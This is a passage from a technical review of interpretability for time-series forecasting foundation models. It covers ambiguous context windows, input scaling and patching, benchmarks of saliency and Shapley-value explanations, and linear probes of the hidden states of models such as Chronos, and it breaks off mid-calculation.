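Take a wave with an amplitude of 1,000 megawatts and a period of 5,000 steps, and suppose the model's context covers 256 steps. That is about 5% of one cycle. If the window is centred on a zero crossing, the load climbs from −160 to +160 megawatts relative to its mean, and the best-fitting straight line is never more than 0.3 megawatts away from it. With random noise of just 2 megawatts in each reading, even a statistical test built to look for exactly this bend would find it smaller than one standard error. The wave and the line only come apart later:

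| Steps after the window | Wave (megawatts) | Straight line (megawatts) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 180.0 | 180.5 | 0.5 |
| 96 | 277.8 | 280.8 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 988 | 1,414 | 426 |

Suppose an investigator gives a network this window, finds the same pattern in its hidden states as for straight lines, and gets a forecast that keeps climbing. These results show only that, on windows of this length, the network responds to the series as it does to a straight line. They don't show that it represents a trend, because a network would behave the same way if it had one response to everything slow, repeated the latest average step, or had estimated a very long period. A 96-step forecast can't separate these possibilities. Testing a stronger claim requires a longer window or a much longer horizon, where the possible laws give different values. The difference can matter to users. *Aionoscope*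 (Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero, 2026) points out that two windows can support similar short forecasts and still call for different decisions.

Test designers avoid the problem by excluding ambiguous windows. *Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses only oscillations that complete at least two cycles in the context, and excludes decays that look nearly straight. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues, 2026) also sets a minimum of two cycles per window. This gives every test series a well-defined answer, but real contexts are not selected this way.

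Even an ideal forecaster need not settle on one law. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, write the forecast with the smallest expected squared error as

E[y | window] = ∫ E[y | window, φ] p(φ | window) dφ

Here φ stands for the parameters of a process that could have produced the series, and p(φ | window) is the probability of those parameters given the readings. The ideal forecast averages the forecasts from all plausible processes, weighted by their probabilities. If the straight line has a probability of 70% and the wave 30%, the ideal forecast 1,000 steps ahead is 1,286 megawatts, which neither the line nor the wave predicts. A model that makes this forecast therefore can't be described as predicting only a trend or only a cycle.

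Butera and colleagues also show that a model shared across many series can need older readings to work out which process produced a series. They prove this for processes in which the next value depends only on the last P values. If those P values leave some doubt about which process is at work, the shared model needs more than P values to reach the lowest possible error. In a simulation with P = 2, small networks trained on one series each came close to the lowest error with two values, while a network shared by 1,000 series needed far more.

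They then tested two foundation models, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL, on traffic, energy and climate data. Each input joined a stretch of the series from more than two weeks earlier directly to the latest 24 values. On most of the datasets, lengthening the old stretch affected the error in much the same way as lengthening an ordinary window. The old readings apparently helped the models identify the kind of series. An engineer who learns that a Tuesday three weeks ago affected today's forecast therefore can't conclude that today's demand depends on that Tuesday.

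Longer contexts reduce the ambiguity. In *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a simple classifier used Chronos-2's hidden states to identify the kind of shift in a series. Its score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.89 with 64 time steps of context to 0.97 with 512. Short contexts may also distort forecasts. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) quotes the developers of the first Chronos as saying that it tends to underestimate a trend when the context is too short. The model would make this error if it averaged over laws with and without a trend, but there could be other causes.

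Statisticians can't tell from this window whether the signal is a line or part of a wave either. But they write down which one they assumed, so a reader knows which assumption to dispute.

### Frequency and phase are spread over the whole window

Some signal properties are easy to calculate from raw values. The slope of the best-fitting line is

b = Σ(t − t̄)yₜ / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the middle of the window. This is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights that are the same for every series.

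No such weights exist for frequency. For a wave yₜ = A sin(ωt + φ), with ω = 2π/P, the identity sin(x + ω) + sin(x − ω) = 2 sin x cos ω gives

yₜ₊₁ + yₜ₋₁ = 2 cos(ω) yₜ, and so cos ω = (yₜ₊₁ + yₜ₋₁) / (2yₜ)

The frequency depends on a ratio of readings, so doubling every reading leaves it unchanged but doubles any weighted sum of them. Phase is a further problem because, for any weights wₜ, the sum Σwₜ A sin(ωt + φ) averages to zero over all starting phases φ at every frequency ω. If all phases are equally likely, the sum is uncorrelated with ω, so no weighted sum of the readings estimates the frequency better than always guessing the average. A rule that uses the size of the sum can do better, but it isn't linear.

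To find the phase, we can rewrite the wave as a sin ωt + b cos ωt, where a = A cos φ and b = A sin φ. We can calculate a and b as weighted sums, but the weights depend on ω, so the frequency must be known first. The phase is then the angle whose tangent is b/a, which is another ratio.

No single part of the curve is enough to determine the frequency, either. For periods of 24 and 25 hours, 2 cos ω is 1.932 and 1.937, and a little noise hides the difference. Two such waves that start together are still close after a day, but after 300 hours one is at its highest when the other is at its lowest. The evidence for the period builds up over the whole window, so there are no particular hours to highlight on a map of important hours.

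Experimental results match the algebra. Yang and colleagues found that weighted sums of raw values recovered a signal's trend almost perfectly but barely recovered its frequency. Chemeris and colleagues mixed waves, trends, noise and sudden events, and found that a weighted sum of the raw waveform identified which of these were present no better than chance.

A weighted sum of raw readings can't give a signal's frequency, so if a weighted sum of hidden states does, the network must have done some of the computation. Recovering slope this way is much weaker evidence, because a weighted sum of the raw readings already gives it. Images have the same obstacle, since no weighted sum of pixels detects a cat wherever it sits in a photograph, but in signals it affects even terms as basic as "period".

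### Scaling and patching change the signal before the first layer

Chronos-2 scales the entire context by one mean and one standard deviation, and this step by itself keeps a straight line straight. Other models can't easily do the same. Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026) explain in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* that many models learn by predicting each patch from the ones before it, so a mean over the whole window would leak future values into the prediction. The original TimesFM therefore calculates the mean and standard deviation from the first patch alone. Toto, Datadog's model, scales each patch by the mean and standard deviation of all values up to the end of that patch.

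The effect of Toto's rule is easy to work out for the line 1, 2, 3, …, 8 in patches of two. The first patch has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so 1 and 2 become −1 and 1. With the running values for the later patches, the full series becomes

−1, 1 | 0.45, 1.34 | 0.88, 1.46 | 1.09, 1.53

The straight line is now a sawtooth, and the rise within each patch has shrunk from 2 to 0.44. A person looking at the network's input would not call it a trend. Developers still have good reason to use such a rule, because in tests with a 300-million-parameter model, Vilhes and colleagues found that running scaling followed by sinh⁻¹ was one of the two most accurate schemes.

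Scaling can also discard useful information. Ennadir, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Wary of Your Time Series Preprocessing*, trained classifiers with different kinds of scaling. On a set of recorded Japanese vowels, accuracy was 79.8% when they scaled each channel separately and 98.1% when they didn't scale. On other datasets, scaling made little difference. These networks were trained for one task, but a foundation model whose input was scaled the same way would also lack the lost information.

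Patching mostly rearranges information. If hourly data with a daily cycle is cut into patches of 16 values, each patch starts two-thirds of a cycle after the one before. This produces three kinds of patch that repeat every 48 hours, so comparing whole patches suggests a two-day rhythm. This is a form of *aliasing*, in which sampling at wide intervals makes one frequency look like another. Patches of 24 values would all be identical. *Zeus* (2026) points out that attention between patches then has no differences to use, and the model has to find the whole cycle inside each patch.

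*Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) adds that cutting a wave into short patches spreads its energy across neighbouring frequencies, which it describes as a loss of information. But the patches together still contain every reading, so the loss applies only to what each patch shows on its own.

Larger patches also change what the network learns. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of Chronos-Bolt, a patch-based successor to the first Chronos, on a signal made of one slow and one fast wave. The version with 16-value patches largely missed the fast wave, unlike the version that took in single values.

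*The language of time* (2025) defends patching by arguing that it filters out mainly noise and keeps what the task needs. That may hold for many everyday series, but Yu and colleagues note that in chaotic systems the fast components shape how the series evolves. Their own theory gives some reason for optimism about interpretability, because it implies that even a network with random weights maps patches with similar frequencies close to a small shared set of directions in its vector space, and patches with different frequencies to nearly perpendicular ones.

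### No shared vocabulary and no stated law

A model trained only on heartbeats might have features that a cardiologist could name. In a model trained on heartbeats, power grids and web traffic, one feature may respond to a surge in any of the three. A label that fits all of them has to be general, such as "steep rise", and leaves out what the cardiologist or the grid engineer wants to know. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) observe in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* that the breadth of the training data also makes it hard to say which series are unlike the data the model was trained on.

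A time-series model is easier to interpret when it is restricted to one field. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (2026) studies Toto, which Datadog built for server monitoring. That field already has a system of labels for its data, so researchers could check Toto's hidden states against those labels on real time series.

A classical forecasting model also has an explicit law and explicit parameters. Ansari and colleagues describe Chronos-2 as a shift "from fitting parameters to inferring dynamics", and call for more work on interpretability as such models take on a larger role. Without explicit parameters, an investigator has to guess which quantities to look for. Even if the guess is right, the network may not store that quantity as a single number, because each number may mix several properties. Yang and colleagues therefore define their parameters by how the series behaves.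 The frequency of a series, for example, stays the same however a network mixes the numbers it stores.

### Many users and few builders

When organisations trained their own forecasting models, they knew what data went into them and could ask a colleague about odd results. Now a grid operator, for example, can download a model developed by Amazon or Google. Jander and colleagues argue that the operator then loses insight into the model's likely biases and failures, and that one flaw can affect many applications, which creates a concentration risk. The people who need explanations also have less in common, so one explanation of a forecast is unlikely to suit them all.

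Jander and colleagues acknowledge that centralisation also has an advantage. Thousands of organisations can rely on one thorough study of a shared model, whereas nobody would have paid to study each small model as thoroughly. Researchers who don't work for the developers can also do such a study, because many of the leading models are free to download.

### Which difficulties are particular to signals

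Every widely shared model has a gap between its builders and its users, and internal numbers that can be mixed freely. Language models are also commonly trained across fields, but they use the same words as their readers, so the two still share a vocabulary. For signals, the only vocabulary that applies across fields is the names of shapes. Images also have units without a dictionary entry and properties spread over many inputs, but people's ability to recognise pictures makes up for much of the difficulty.

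Ambiguous windows and scaling are the problems that most distinguish time-series models from language models. Readers usually notice when a sentence is ambiguous, but a short window of a slow wave looks exactly like a straight line. Language models also split their input into units, but people can reconstruct the original text from those units. Nobody can tell from scaled values alone whether an electrical load rose by 3 megawatts or 3 gigawatts.

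### Why signals may be easier to study than language

Signals are also easier than language to generate with exact properties. A short program can produce a wave with a period of exactly 24 steps, but nobody has a formula for producing sentences with a precise degree of sarcasm. Chemeris and colleagues built a generator that combines up to three of 14 components, including trends, waves, noise and sudden events. It outputs each series with the exact values of the parameters used, such as the time of a spike or the phase of a wave.

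Researchers can also change one parameter of a synthetic signal while keeping everything else the same, including the random noise, and calculate how its future values should change. This is harder with text, where making a sentence more polite means changing its words, which may also change its meaning, length and rhythm.

The computation may be simpler too. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, found that a one-layer forecaster roughly matched deeper ones on standard benchmarks and showed no sign of representing many more features than its vectors have dimensions. But each network was small and trained on a single dataset. A foundation model must also identify what kind of series it has been given.

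Exact labels are also limited, because they describe the program that generated the signal, not the network that processes it. The slow wave would be labeled with its true period of 5,000 steps. A network that represents the 256-step window as a straight line would not match that label, even though it had processed the data correctly.

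## Benchmark tests of explanations that highlight parts of the input

Researchers who generate a signal know which readings they made informative, so they can test whether a saliency map gives those readings the highest scores. Most of these tests use *classifiers*, networks that sort series into classes such as normal and abnormal heartbeats. Work on forecasting foundation models is more recent and has rarely had a known right answer to check against.

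### Three ways to score an input

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the output f changes per unit of change in reading xᵢ. For the classical forecaster ŷₜ = c + 0.6yₜ₋₉₆ + 0.3yₜ₋₆₇₂, the gradients are always 0.6 for the day before and 0.3 for the week before. In a network they vary with the input, and an important reading can have a gradient near zero if the output has levelled off. *Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input x̂, the baseline, to the actual input x:

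IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̂ + s(x − x̂)) ds

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̂), the forecast from the actual input minus the forecast from the baseline. Suppose demand was 35 gigawatts a day earlier and 34 a week earlier. With a baseline of 30 gigawatts throughout, the classical forecaster's scores are 0.6 × 5 = 3 and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. With a baseline of zero, the scores are 21 and 10.2. The forecast is the same in both cases, so a score can only be interpreted relative to its baseline.

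*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are n groups of readings, and f(S) is the output when the network receives only the groups in S:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out group i

This is the average change from adding group i, taken over every order in which the groups can be added. Suppose a model forecasts 8 gigawatts with no data, and 10 with Monday's readings, Tuesday's readings or both. Monday's readings add 2 if they come first and nothing if they come second, so their score is 1, and Tuesday's score is the same. Yet removing either day from the full data would not change the forecast. The calculation needs 2ⁿ runs of the model for n groups, or about a million for 20 groups.

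The third approach learns a *mask*, a grid M with a 1 for each reading to keep and a 0 for each reading to replace with some filler b:

X′ = M ⊙ X + (1 − M) ⊙ b

where ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. The aim is to keep as few readings as possible while f(X′) stays close to f(X). Nobody can try every mask, so software learns a probability of being kept for each cell. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) adds the requirement that the kept readings be necessary as well as sufficient. The choice of filler matters too: *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) describes two popular methods, Dynamask and ExtremalMask, that differ mainly in what they put in the masked regions.

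### The right time but the wrong variable

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first systematic test of saliency methods for series with many variables. Each artificial series had 50 variables and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. The researchers generated the values using seven kinds of random process, then typically added 1 to a block of cells in one class and subtracted 1 from a block in the other. They trained recurrent, convolutional and Transformer networks to tell the classes apart, and reported results for networks with more than 95% accuracy. They compared ten saliency methods with a random ranking.

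Most methods found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every variable at those steps, whether or not it was informative. In many cases the maps were little better than random. For a grid forecast, a map with this fault might correctly highlight 18:00 yesterday but give high scores to temperature, wind and the holiday calendar alike.

The same methods worked much better when a convolutional network treated the series as an image, or when the researchers flattened all the variables into a single long series. The problem therefore seems to come from networks that handle time and variables differently, though Ismail and colleagues could not explain exactly how it arises.

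Their remedy has two steps. First, blank out all variables at one time step, recompute the whole map R, and add up how much it changed:

Δₜ = Σ |R(X) − R(X̄)|

where X̄ is the series with that step blanked. Then, for time steps where Δₜ exceeds a threshold, do the same for individual variables. The final score of a cell is the product of its time score and its variable score. On a convolutional network, this raised the gradient method's combined precision and recall from 0.33 to 0.40 for a fixed block and from 0.23 to 0.34 for a moving one. (Precision is the share of highlighted cells that are informative, recall is the share of informative cells that the map highlights, and 1 is perfect.) The gain is real but modest, and it requires recomputing the map many times.

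The benchmark also has a weakness that affects later benchmarks. In the versions with larger informative blocks, more than 35% of the input's 2,500 cells carry the class signal. With independent noise of variance 1, a network that averages n of these cells is right with probability Φ(√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For n = 3 that is 96%. A network could pass the accuracy threshold using three cells and ignoring hundreds of other informative ones. A map that highlighted only the three it used would be faithful but have almost no recall. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network might not need every informative cell, and they include smaller blocks, which have less redundancy.

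### The off-distribution problem

Ismail and colleagues also tested maps by replacing the highlighted cells and measuring how much accuracy fell. They could draw realistic replacements because they had written the program that generated the data. Real data comes with no such program, so the usual replacements are zeros, averages or noise. Replacing an afternoon of national load readings with zeros makes the input look like a blackout. Accuracy may then fall because the afternoon was important, or because the network responds strangely to a series unlike any in its training data. Researchers call this the *off-distribution* or *out-of-distribution* problem.

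When a model scales its input, masking some readings can also change the unmasked ones. In the artificial two-week load series, replacing day seven with zeros raises the standard deviation from 3.2 to 8.7. A model that divides by the standard deviation of the whole context would therefore shrink the daily swings on the other 13 days to little more than a third of the size they would have without masking. Any change in the forecast would partly reflect this shrinkage.

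Experiments confirm that the choice of filler affects the test result. In *TIMEX++*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) took recordings of brain activity used to detect epilepsy and removed the 10% of readings that their method scored highest. The classifier's performance score was 0.85 when they filled the gaps with averages and 0.36 when they filled the same gaps with zeros.

TimeX++ deals with the problem by training a small extra network to turn each masked series into a complete one. The new series has to resemble the original data and lead the classifier to the same output. On one artificial dataset, the new series had a divergence of 0.06 from the originals (0 means identical distributions), compared with 0.32 for series filled in with averages, 0.40 with zeros and 0.50 with noise. On a second measure of distance, though, the series filled in with noise were closer to the originals than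 those from TimeX++.

*Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (2025) takes another approach, masking inputs during training so that the model has already seen masked inputs. TimeSAE, a method based on sparse autoencoders, also tries to address the problem. The problem remains open, and *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) still calls it a critical flaw of methods that mask or alter the input.

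### Better scores on newer benchmarks

*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) changed the unit of explanation to segments of a series. The method learns a small set of shapelets, the short characteristic segments described earlier, and finds the stretches of a series that match them. It then uses a Shapley calculation to estimate how much each stretch contributes to the model's prediction. To remove a stretch, the software replaces it with a straight line between its two ends, which avoids the sudden jumps that zeros create.

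The table gives the combined precision and recall of several methods of explaining Transformer classifiers. TimeX is the predecessor of TimeX++. The first four datasets are artificial. Liu and colleagues used the first two, and Huang and colleagues used the other two. The last dataset contains recordings of real heartbeats.

| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | MCC-E | MCC-H | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
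| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Dynamask | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| TimeX | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| TimeX++ | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ShapeX | – | – | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The newer methods score higher, but the size of the gain depends on the data. TimeX++ scores much higher than integrated gradients on MCC-H, where the informative pattern is taller than the rest of the signal. The two methods score about the same on MCC-E, where the pattern is no taller than its surroundings. Huang and colleagues suspect that TimeX and TimeX++ tend to flag outliers.

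The same spike in a heart signal may mean one thing during exercise and another at rest. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the whole series to adjust which segments it evaluates. On artificial data where identical patterns matter only in some contexts, it improved on the strongest earlier method by 30% on average.

The heartbeat column scores explanations against the QRS complex, the main spike of each beat, because doctors can detect arrhythmias there, but the classifier may rely on something else. Huang and colleagues tested a version of ShapeX that skips the Shapley calculation and only reports where the learned shapelets match the series. The shapelets are learned from the data's class labels, so this version never uses the classifier it is supposed to explain. It still scored 0.70, above TimeX++, although its recall was much lower than that of the full method.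 A map can therefore score well on this kind of benchmark by finding where the classes differ, regardless of what the classifier relies on.

Tests that replace parts of the input avoid this objection because they query the classifier. Huang and colleagues replaced the lowest-scoring readings first, which should do little harm if the map is right. Across 112 public datasets, average classifier performance stayed highest when ShapeX's maps were used to choose the readings. But these tests bring back the off-distribution problem, because the altered inputs may be unlike the data the classifier was trained on.

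### Maps that change when the window moves

An engineer who reruns a forecast an hour later gives the model almost the same context, shifted by a few steps. If the saliency map changes completely, it's hard to know which version to believe. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, simulated such shifts using five real datasets, including one on power demand. They placed each series near the start, middle or end of a longer window, added three variables, and filled those variables and the rest of the window with noise. They then compared how a saliency method ranked the same readings in the three positions.

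Their measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. For Transformers on the power data, τ was 0.04, −0.05 and 0.03 for the three saliency methods they tried. Recurrent networks scored much higher, from 0.85 to 0.94, but for a bad reason, since their maps put most of the importance on the last few time steps. When the real data sat in the middle of the window, one of these very stable maps had none of its top-ranked cells there.

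A network might really use different readings when the series moves, so a map that changes may still be correct. In another test, Balestra and colleagues swapped the informative variable with a noise variable and found that the scores often didn't move with it. They trained separate networks on the swapped and unswapped data, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the networks.

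### Scoring frequencies instead of moments

An accurate map can still be useless if it uses the wrong units. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) demonstrate this in *Time series saliency maps* with two classes of waves of the form cos(2πξt + φ). The frequency ξ is centred on 1 Hz (one cycle per second) in one class and 4 Hz in the other. They built the classifier by hand, so they know exactly how it works. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another passes those above. The network sets the negative values of each filtered signal to zero and averages the result. For a wave of amplitude a, a filter that scales the amplitude by b gives an output of ab/π, and the filter with the larger output determines the class.

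Integrated gradients over time points produces periodic stripes. For an ideal low-pass filter, a zero baseline and a wave of amplitude 1, the score where the wave has height x is proportional to x/2 + 2x²/π. The stripes appear because this score is greatest at every crest. It depends only on height, so the crest of a 1 Hz wave gets the same score as the crest of a 2 Hz wave. The frequency shows up only in the spacing of the stripes, which a reader could measure just as well on the original curve.

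Kechris and colleagues instead rewrite the series as z = T(x), where T could be the Fourier transform, and apply integrated gradients to the new coordinates:

IGᵢ = 2 ∫₀¹ Re[∂(f ∘ T⁻¹)/∂zᵢ · (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)] ds

The network doesn't change, because f(T⁻¹(z)) = f(x). The formula takes the real part, Re, and includes a factor of 2 because Fourier coefficients are complex numbers. For real-valued coordinates, the ordinary formula applies. If T is invertible and both T and its inverse are differentiable, the guarantees hold and the scores still add up to f(x) − f(x̂). For the two classes of wave, the entire score ab/π now falls on the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz component.

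This example shows how much easier the new map is to read, but it is a weak test of faithfulness. With a zero baseline, any frequency absent from the input scores zero. A pure 1 Hz wave would therefore give a single bar at 1 Hz however the network worked, as long as its output for the wave differed from its output for the baseline.

Signals with several components are a harder test. Kechris and colleagues used a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist, whose signal also contains frequencies from movement. Removing the 3% of frequencies with the highest scores changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 9 for randomly chosen frequencies. Removing the top 3% of time points changed it by only 10, but that comparison favours frequencies, since a wave remains visible when a few of its points are missing. In one recording with an error of 27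 beats per minute, the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart, which a user could take as a reason to discard the estimate.

The user has to choose the transform. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce a clean-looking map that misleads.

### Shapley values for foundation models

Most networks need every input they had in training, so an explanation method has to make up values for any it removes. Many forecasting foundation models accept contexts of different lengths and different sets of related series, so a user can leave data out instead. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, leave data out in this way to compute Shapley values for forecasts of hourly electricity load in the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

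They divided the inputs into seven groups. Four are periods of past load: the last day, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, and everything older. The other three are temperature, sunlight, and a flag for Sundays and public holidays. They withheld the oldest readings by shortening the context, and withheld later ones from Chronos-2 by marking them as missing. They removed weather and holiday series entirely. When all seven groups were withheld, they used the average load of the previous 48 weeks as the forecast. Each explanation covered all 2⁷ = 128 combinations of groups, which took about five seconds with Chronos-2 and about six minutes with TabPFN-TS, a model adapted from one for tabular data.

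Past load accounted for 89% of the total importance in Chronos-2, holidays for 4.5%, temperature for 3.6% and sunlight for 2.7%. But adding holidays, temperature and sunlight cut the average error by 27%, from 214 to 156 megawatts. The shares measure how much each input changes the forecast, not how much it improves the forecast. *TempShap* (2026) computes Shapley values for the error instead.

Hertel and colleagues checked whether the scores made sense to people who know power grids. Both models lowered their forecasts on holidays and raised them when a cold day turned colder or when cloud reduced solar output. Chronos-2 forecast too little load on 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas period. The scores plausibly explain this error, since the holiday flag pushed the forecast up but the previous day's low load pulled it down. The researchers did not compare the scores with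 a known right answer, delete the high-scoring inputs or test whether grid operators could use the explanations. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025), earlier work from the same institute, came with an artificial dataset with known explanations, so a stricter check is possible.

Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, have since extended the method to TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3. They note that leaving inputs out avoids the unrealistic combinations created by filling gaps with values from other days. Their accuracy results show that the effect of holidays depends on how the user supplies the calendar. On holidays, TimesFM-3 had a scaled error of 2.12 with no calendar data and 1.55 with a yes-or-no series for each hour and weekday plus a holiday flag. The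 error fell to 1.00 with a single series of the average past value for each hour and weekday, with holidays counted as Sundays.

Leaving data out also has a drawback, because the model then forms a new forecasting rule from whatever remains. Mindful Modeler's *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* compares removing a column with retraining an ordinary model, and notes that the resulting importance may reflect the data rather than the model. In Hertel and colleagues' results, the four periods of past load have similar shares, between 20% and 24%, although one contains 24 readings and another more than 7,000. All four contain the daily cycle, so, like Monday and Tuesday in the earlier example, they may be sharing credit for information that the model could get from any one of them.

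Explanations of this sort are also easier to read when the inputs have names. Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied standard explanation methods to Chronos and several other forecasters in *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting* (2025). They found the explanations more interpretable for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and, in this study, used features that people had designed.

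### Which property of the highlighted data matters

Kechris and colleagues also tried to explain a foundation model's forecasts through named properties. They gave TimesFM artificial series made of an exponential trend and a repeating cycle, separated the two with a standard decomposition, and scored each one's contribution to the forecast. Both contributions were close to correct one step ahead. Further ahead, the error grew from 0.2 to 2.14, mostly because the trend's contribution was 21% too low, while the cycle's was off by only 5%. They concluded that TimesFM gives too little weight to the trend. A map over time points was much less informative because it mostly highlighted the last few readings.

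But these scores don't show that TimesFM represents a trend. The network receives only the sum of the two curves, so adding one unit to the trend at any time step has the same effect as adding one unit to the cycle there. With a zero baseline, the method can only divide the credit for each reading according to the heights of the two curves at that point.

The copying forecaster from the two-week load example shows why this matters. Every value it copies contains both trend and cycle, so the trend gets credit even though the forecaster does not represent a trend. If the series is growing, the copied trend is too low but the copied cycle is right, as in TimesFM's longer forecasts.

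Like the highlighted hours in the two-week load series, Hertel and colleagues' scores don't show which property of the input mattered. A large score for the last day, for example, could reflect any of that day's properties. Finding out which one mattered requires changing one property while keeping the others the same.

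## Probing experiments: what can be read from the hidden states

Researchers often check whether a network's hidden states contain a signal property in a readable form before they change that property to see whether the forecast changes too. To check, they keep the network fixed and train a *probe*, a simple model that predicts the property from the hidden states.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher generates 10,000 artificial load series with known slopes and runs them through Chronos-2. For each series, the researcher averages one layer's hidden states over all patches, which gives a single vector z. A linear probe estimates the slope θ as

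θ̂ = w · z + b

where the weights w and the constant b are the same for every series. Software chooses them to minimise the squared error on 8,000 of the series, and the researcher tests the result on the other 2,000. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)² / Σ(θᵢ − θ̄)²

which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average θ̄, and negative for a worse one. If the score is high, the slope is *recoverable* from that layer. For labels such as "contains a wave", a similar formula produces a probability.

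The probe has to be simple because a large network could compute the slope from almost any scrambled copy of the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking a probe by also training it on random labels, which it can only learn by memorising. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports that selectivity tends to be high for linear probes and low for nonlinear ones.

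Testing a probe on random labels doesn't show whether the network did anything useful, because the probe might be able to read the property directly from the input, as it can with slope. Recovering frequency requires some computation, but in theory even a network with random weights can separate patches by frequency. A probe score therefore needs two baselines, one from the raw input and one from an untrained copy of the network.

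Untrained copies of time-series foundation models can classify series almost as accurately as the pretrained models. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared seven pretrained models with untrained copies. Average accuracy was 68.9% with pretraining and 66.4% without. After a correction for multiple tests, only one pretrained model was statistically significantly more accurate than its untrained copy.

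In *Big Models, Small Gains*, Jain, Kar and colleagues (2026) found larger benefits from pretraining for two forecasters, Chronos-Bolt and the much smaller Reverso. Pretraining helped on five of six datasets, by up to 23 percentage points. Adding information from Reverso's hidden states to a standard classifier of insect wingbeats raised its accuracy by 2.6 points, but an untrained Reverso raised it by 2.7, so that gain is not evidence that pretraining helped. Both studies tested classification, and the untrained baseline for slope or period could be higher or lower.

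### Seven artificial patterns in Chronos and MOMENT

In November 2025, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo applied linear probes to Chronos and MOMENT, a model that learns by filling in masked stretches of a series, in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*. They generated autoregressions, level shifts, random walks, trends, changes in variance, sums of waves, and single waves with an unevenly stretched time axis. At every layer, they fitted probes for the parameters of each pattern.

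Probes recovered the persistence of an autoregression, the slope of a trend and the properties of a level shift with fairly low error. Most patterns could be recovered by the second layer, while changes in variance became easier to recover in deeper layers. Sums of waves and stretched waves were the hardest to recover. Errors were lower for Chronos than for MOMENT on every pattern.

This ranking of properties is uncertain because Pandey and colleagues compared mean squared errors for parameters with different units. A probe that always predicts the average has an error equal to the parameter's variance, which is 0.27 for a persistence spread evenly between −0.9 and 0.9, and 3.3 for a phase spread evenly between 0 and 2π. A phase probe with an R² of 0.9 would therefore have an error of 0.33, which is higher than the error of a persistence probe that always predicts the average. Comparing layers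 or models on the same property avoids this problem.

The study also reports no baseline from probing the raw input or an untrained network. This matters most for slope, because the researchers standardised each trend series before feeding it to the model, which makes all noiseless rising lines identical. A probe can then estimate the original slope only from how clearly the line stands out from the noise. The persistence result is more informative, because a linear rule on the raw series can't recover persistence. Flipping the sign of every reading reverses any weighted sum of the readings but leaves persistence unchanged. Some nonlinear step in the network must therefore have made persistence readable to the probe, though an untrained network might also provide such a step.

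### Mixtures of two patterns

Pandey and colleagues also combined pairs of patterns, either by adding two series point by point or by joining segments of them. Probes trained on single patterns did worse on the mixtures, which the researchers attributed to interference between the patterns. Yet the vector for a mixture pointed in nearly the same direction as the sum of the vectors for its two parts. They measured this with the cosine,

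cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was close to 1 in most layers, and they concluded that the models combine patterns almost linearly.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose the vectors add exactly, so that a trend plus a wave has the vector z_trend + z_wave. A slope probe then outputs

w · z_trend + w · z_wave + b

and the middle term is an error. The probe saw only pure trends in training, so nothing pushed that term towards zero. The slope may still be there, and a probe trained on mixtures might recover it.

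The high cosines are harder to interpret because the study reports no control with unrelated series. Suppose that every vector consists of the same large component, of length 10, plus an individual part of length 1, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another and to the large component. For three unrelated series, the cosine between the sum of two vectors and the third is then

200 / (√402 × √101) ≈ 0.993

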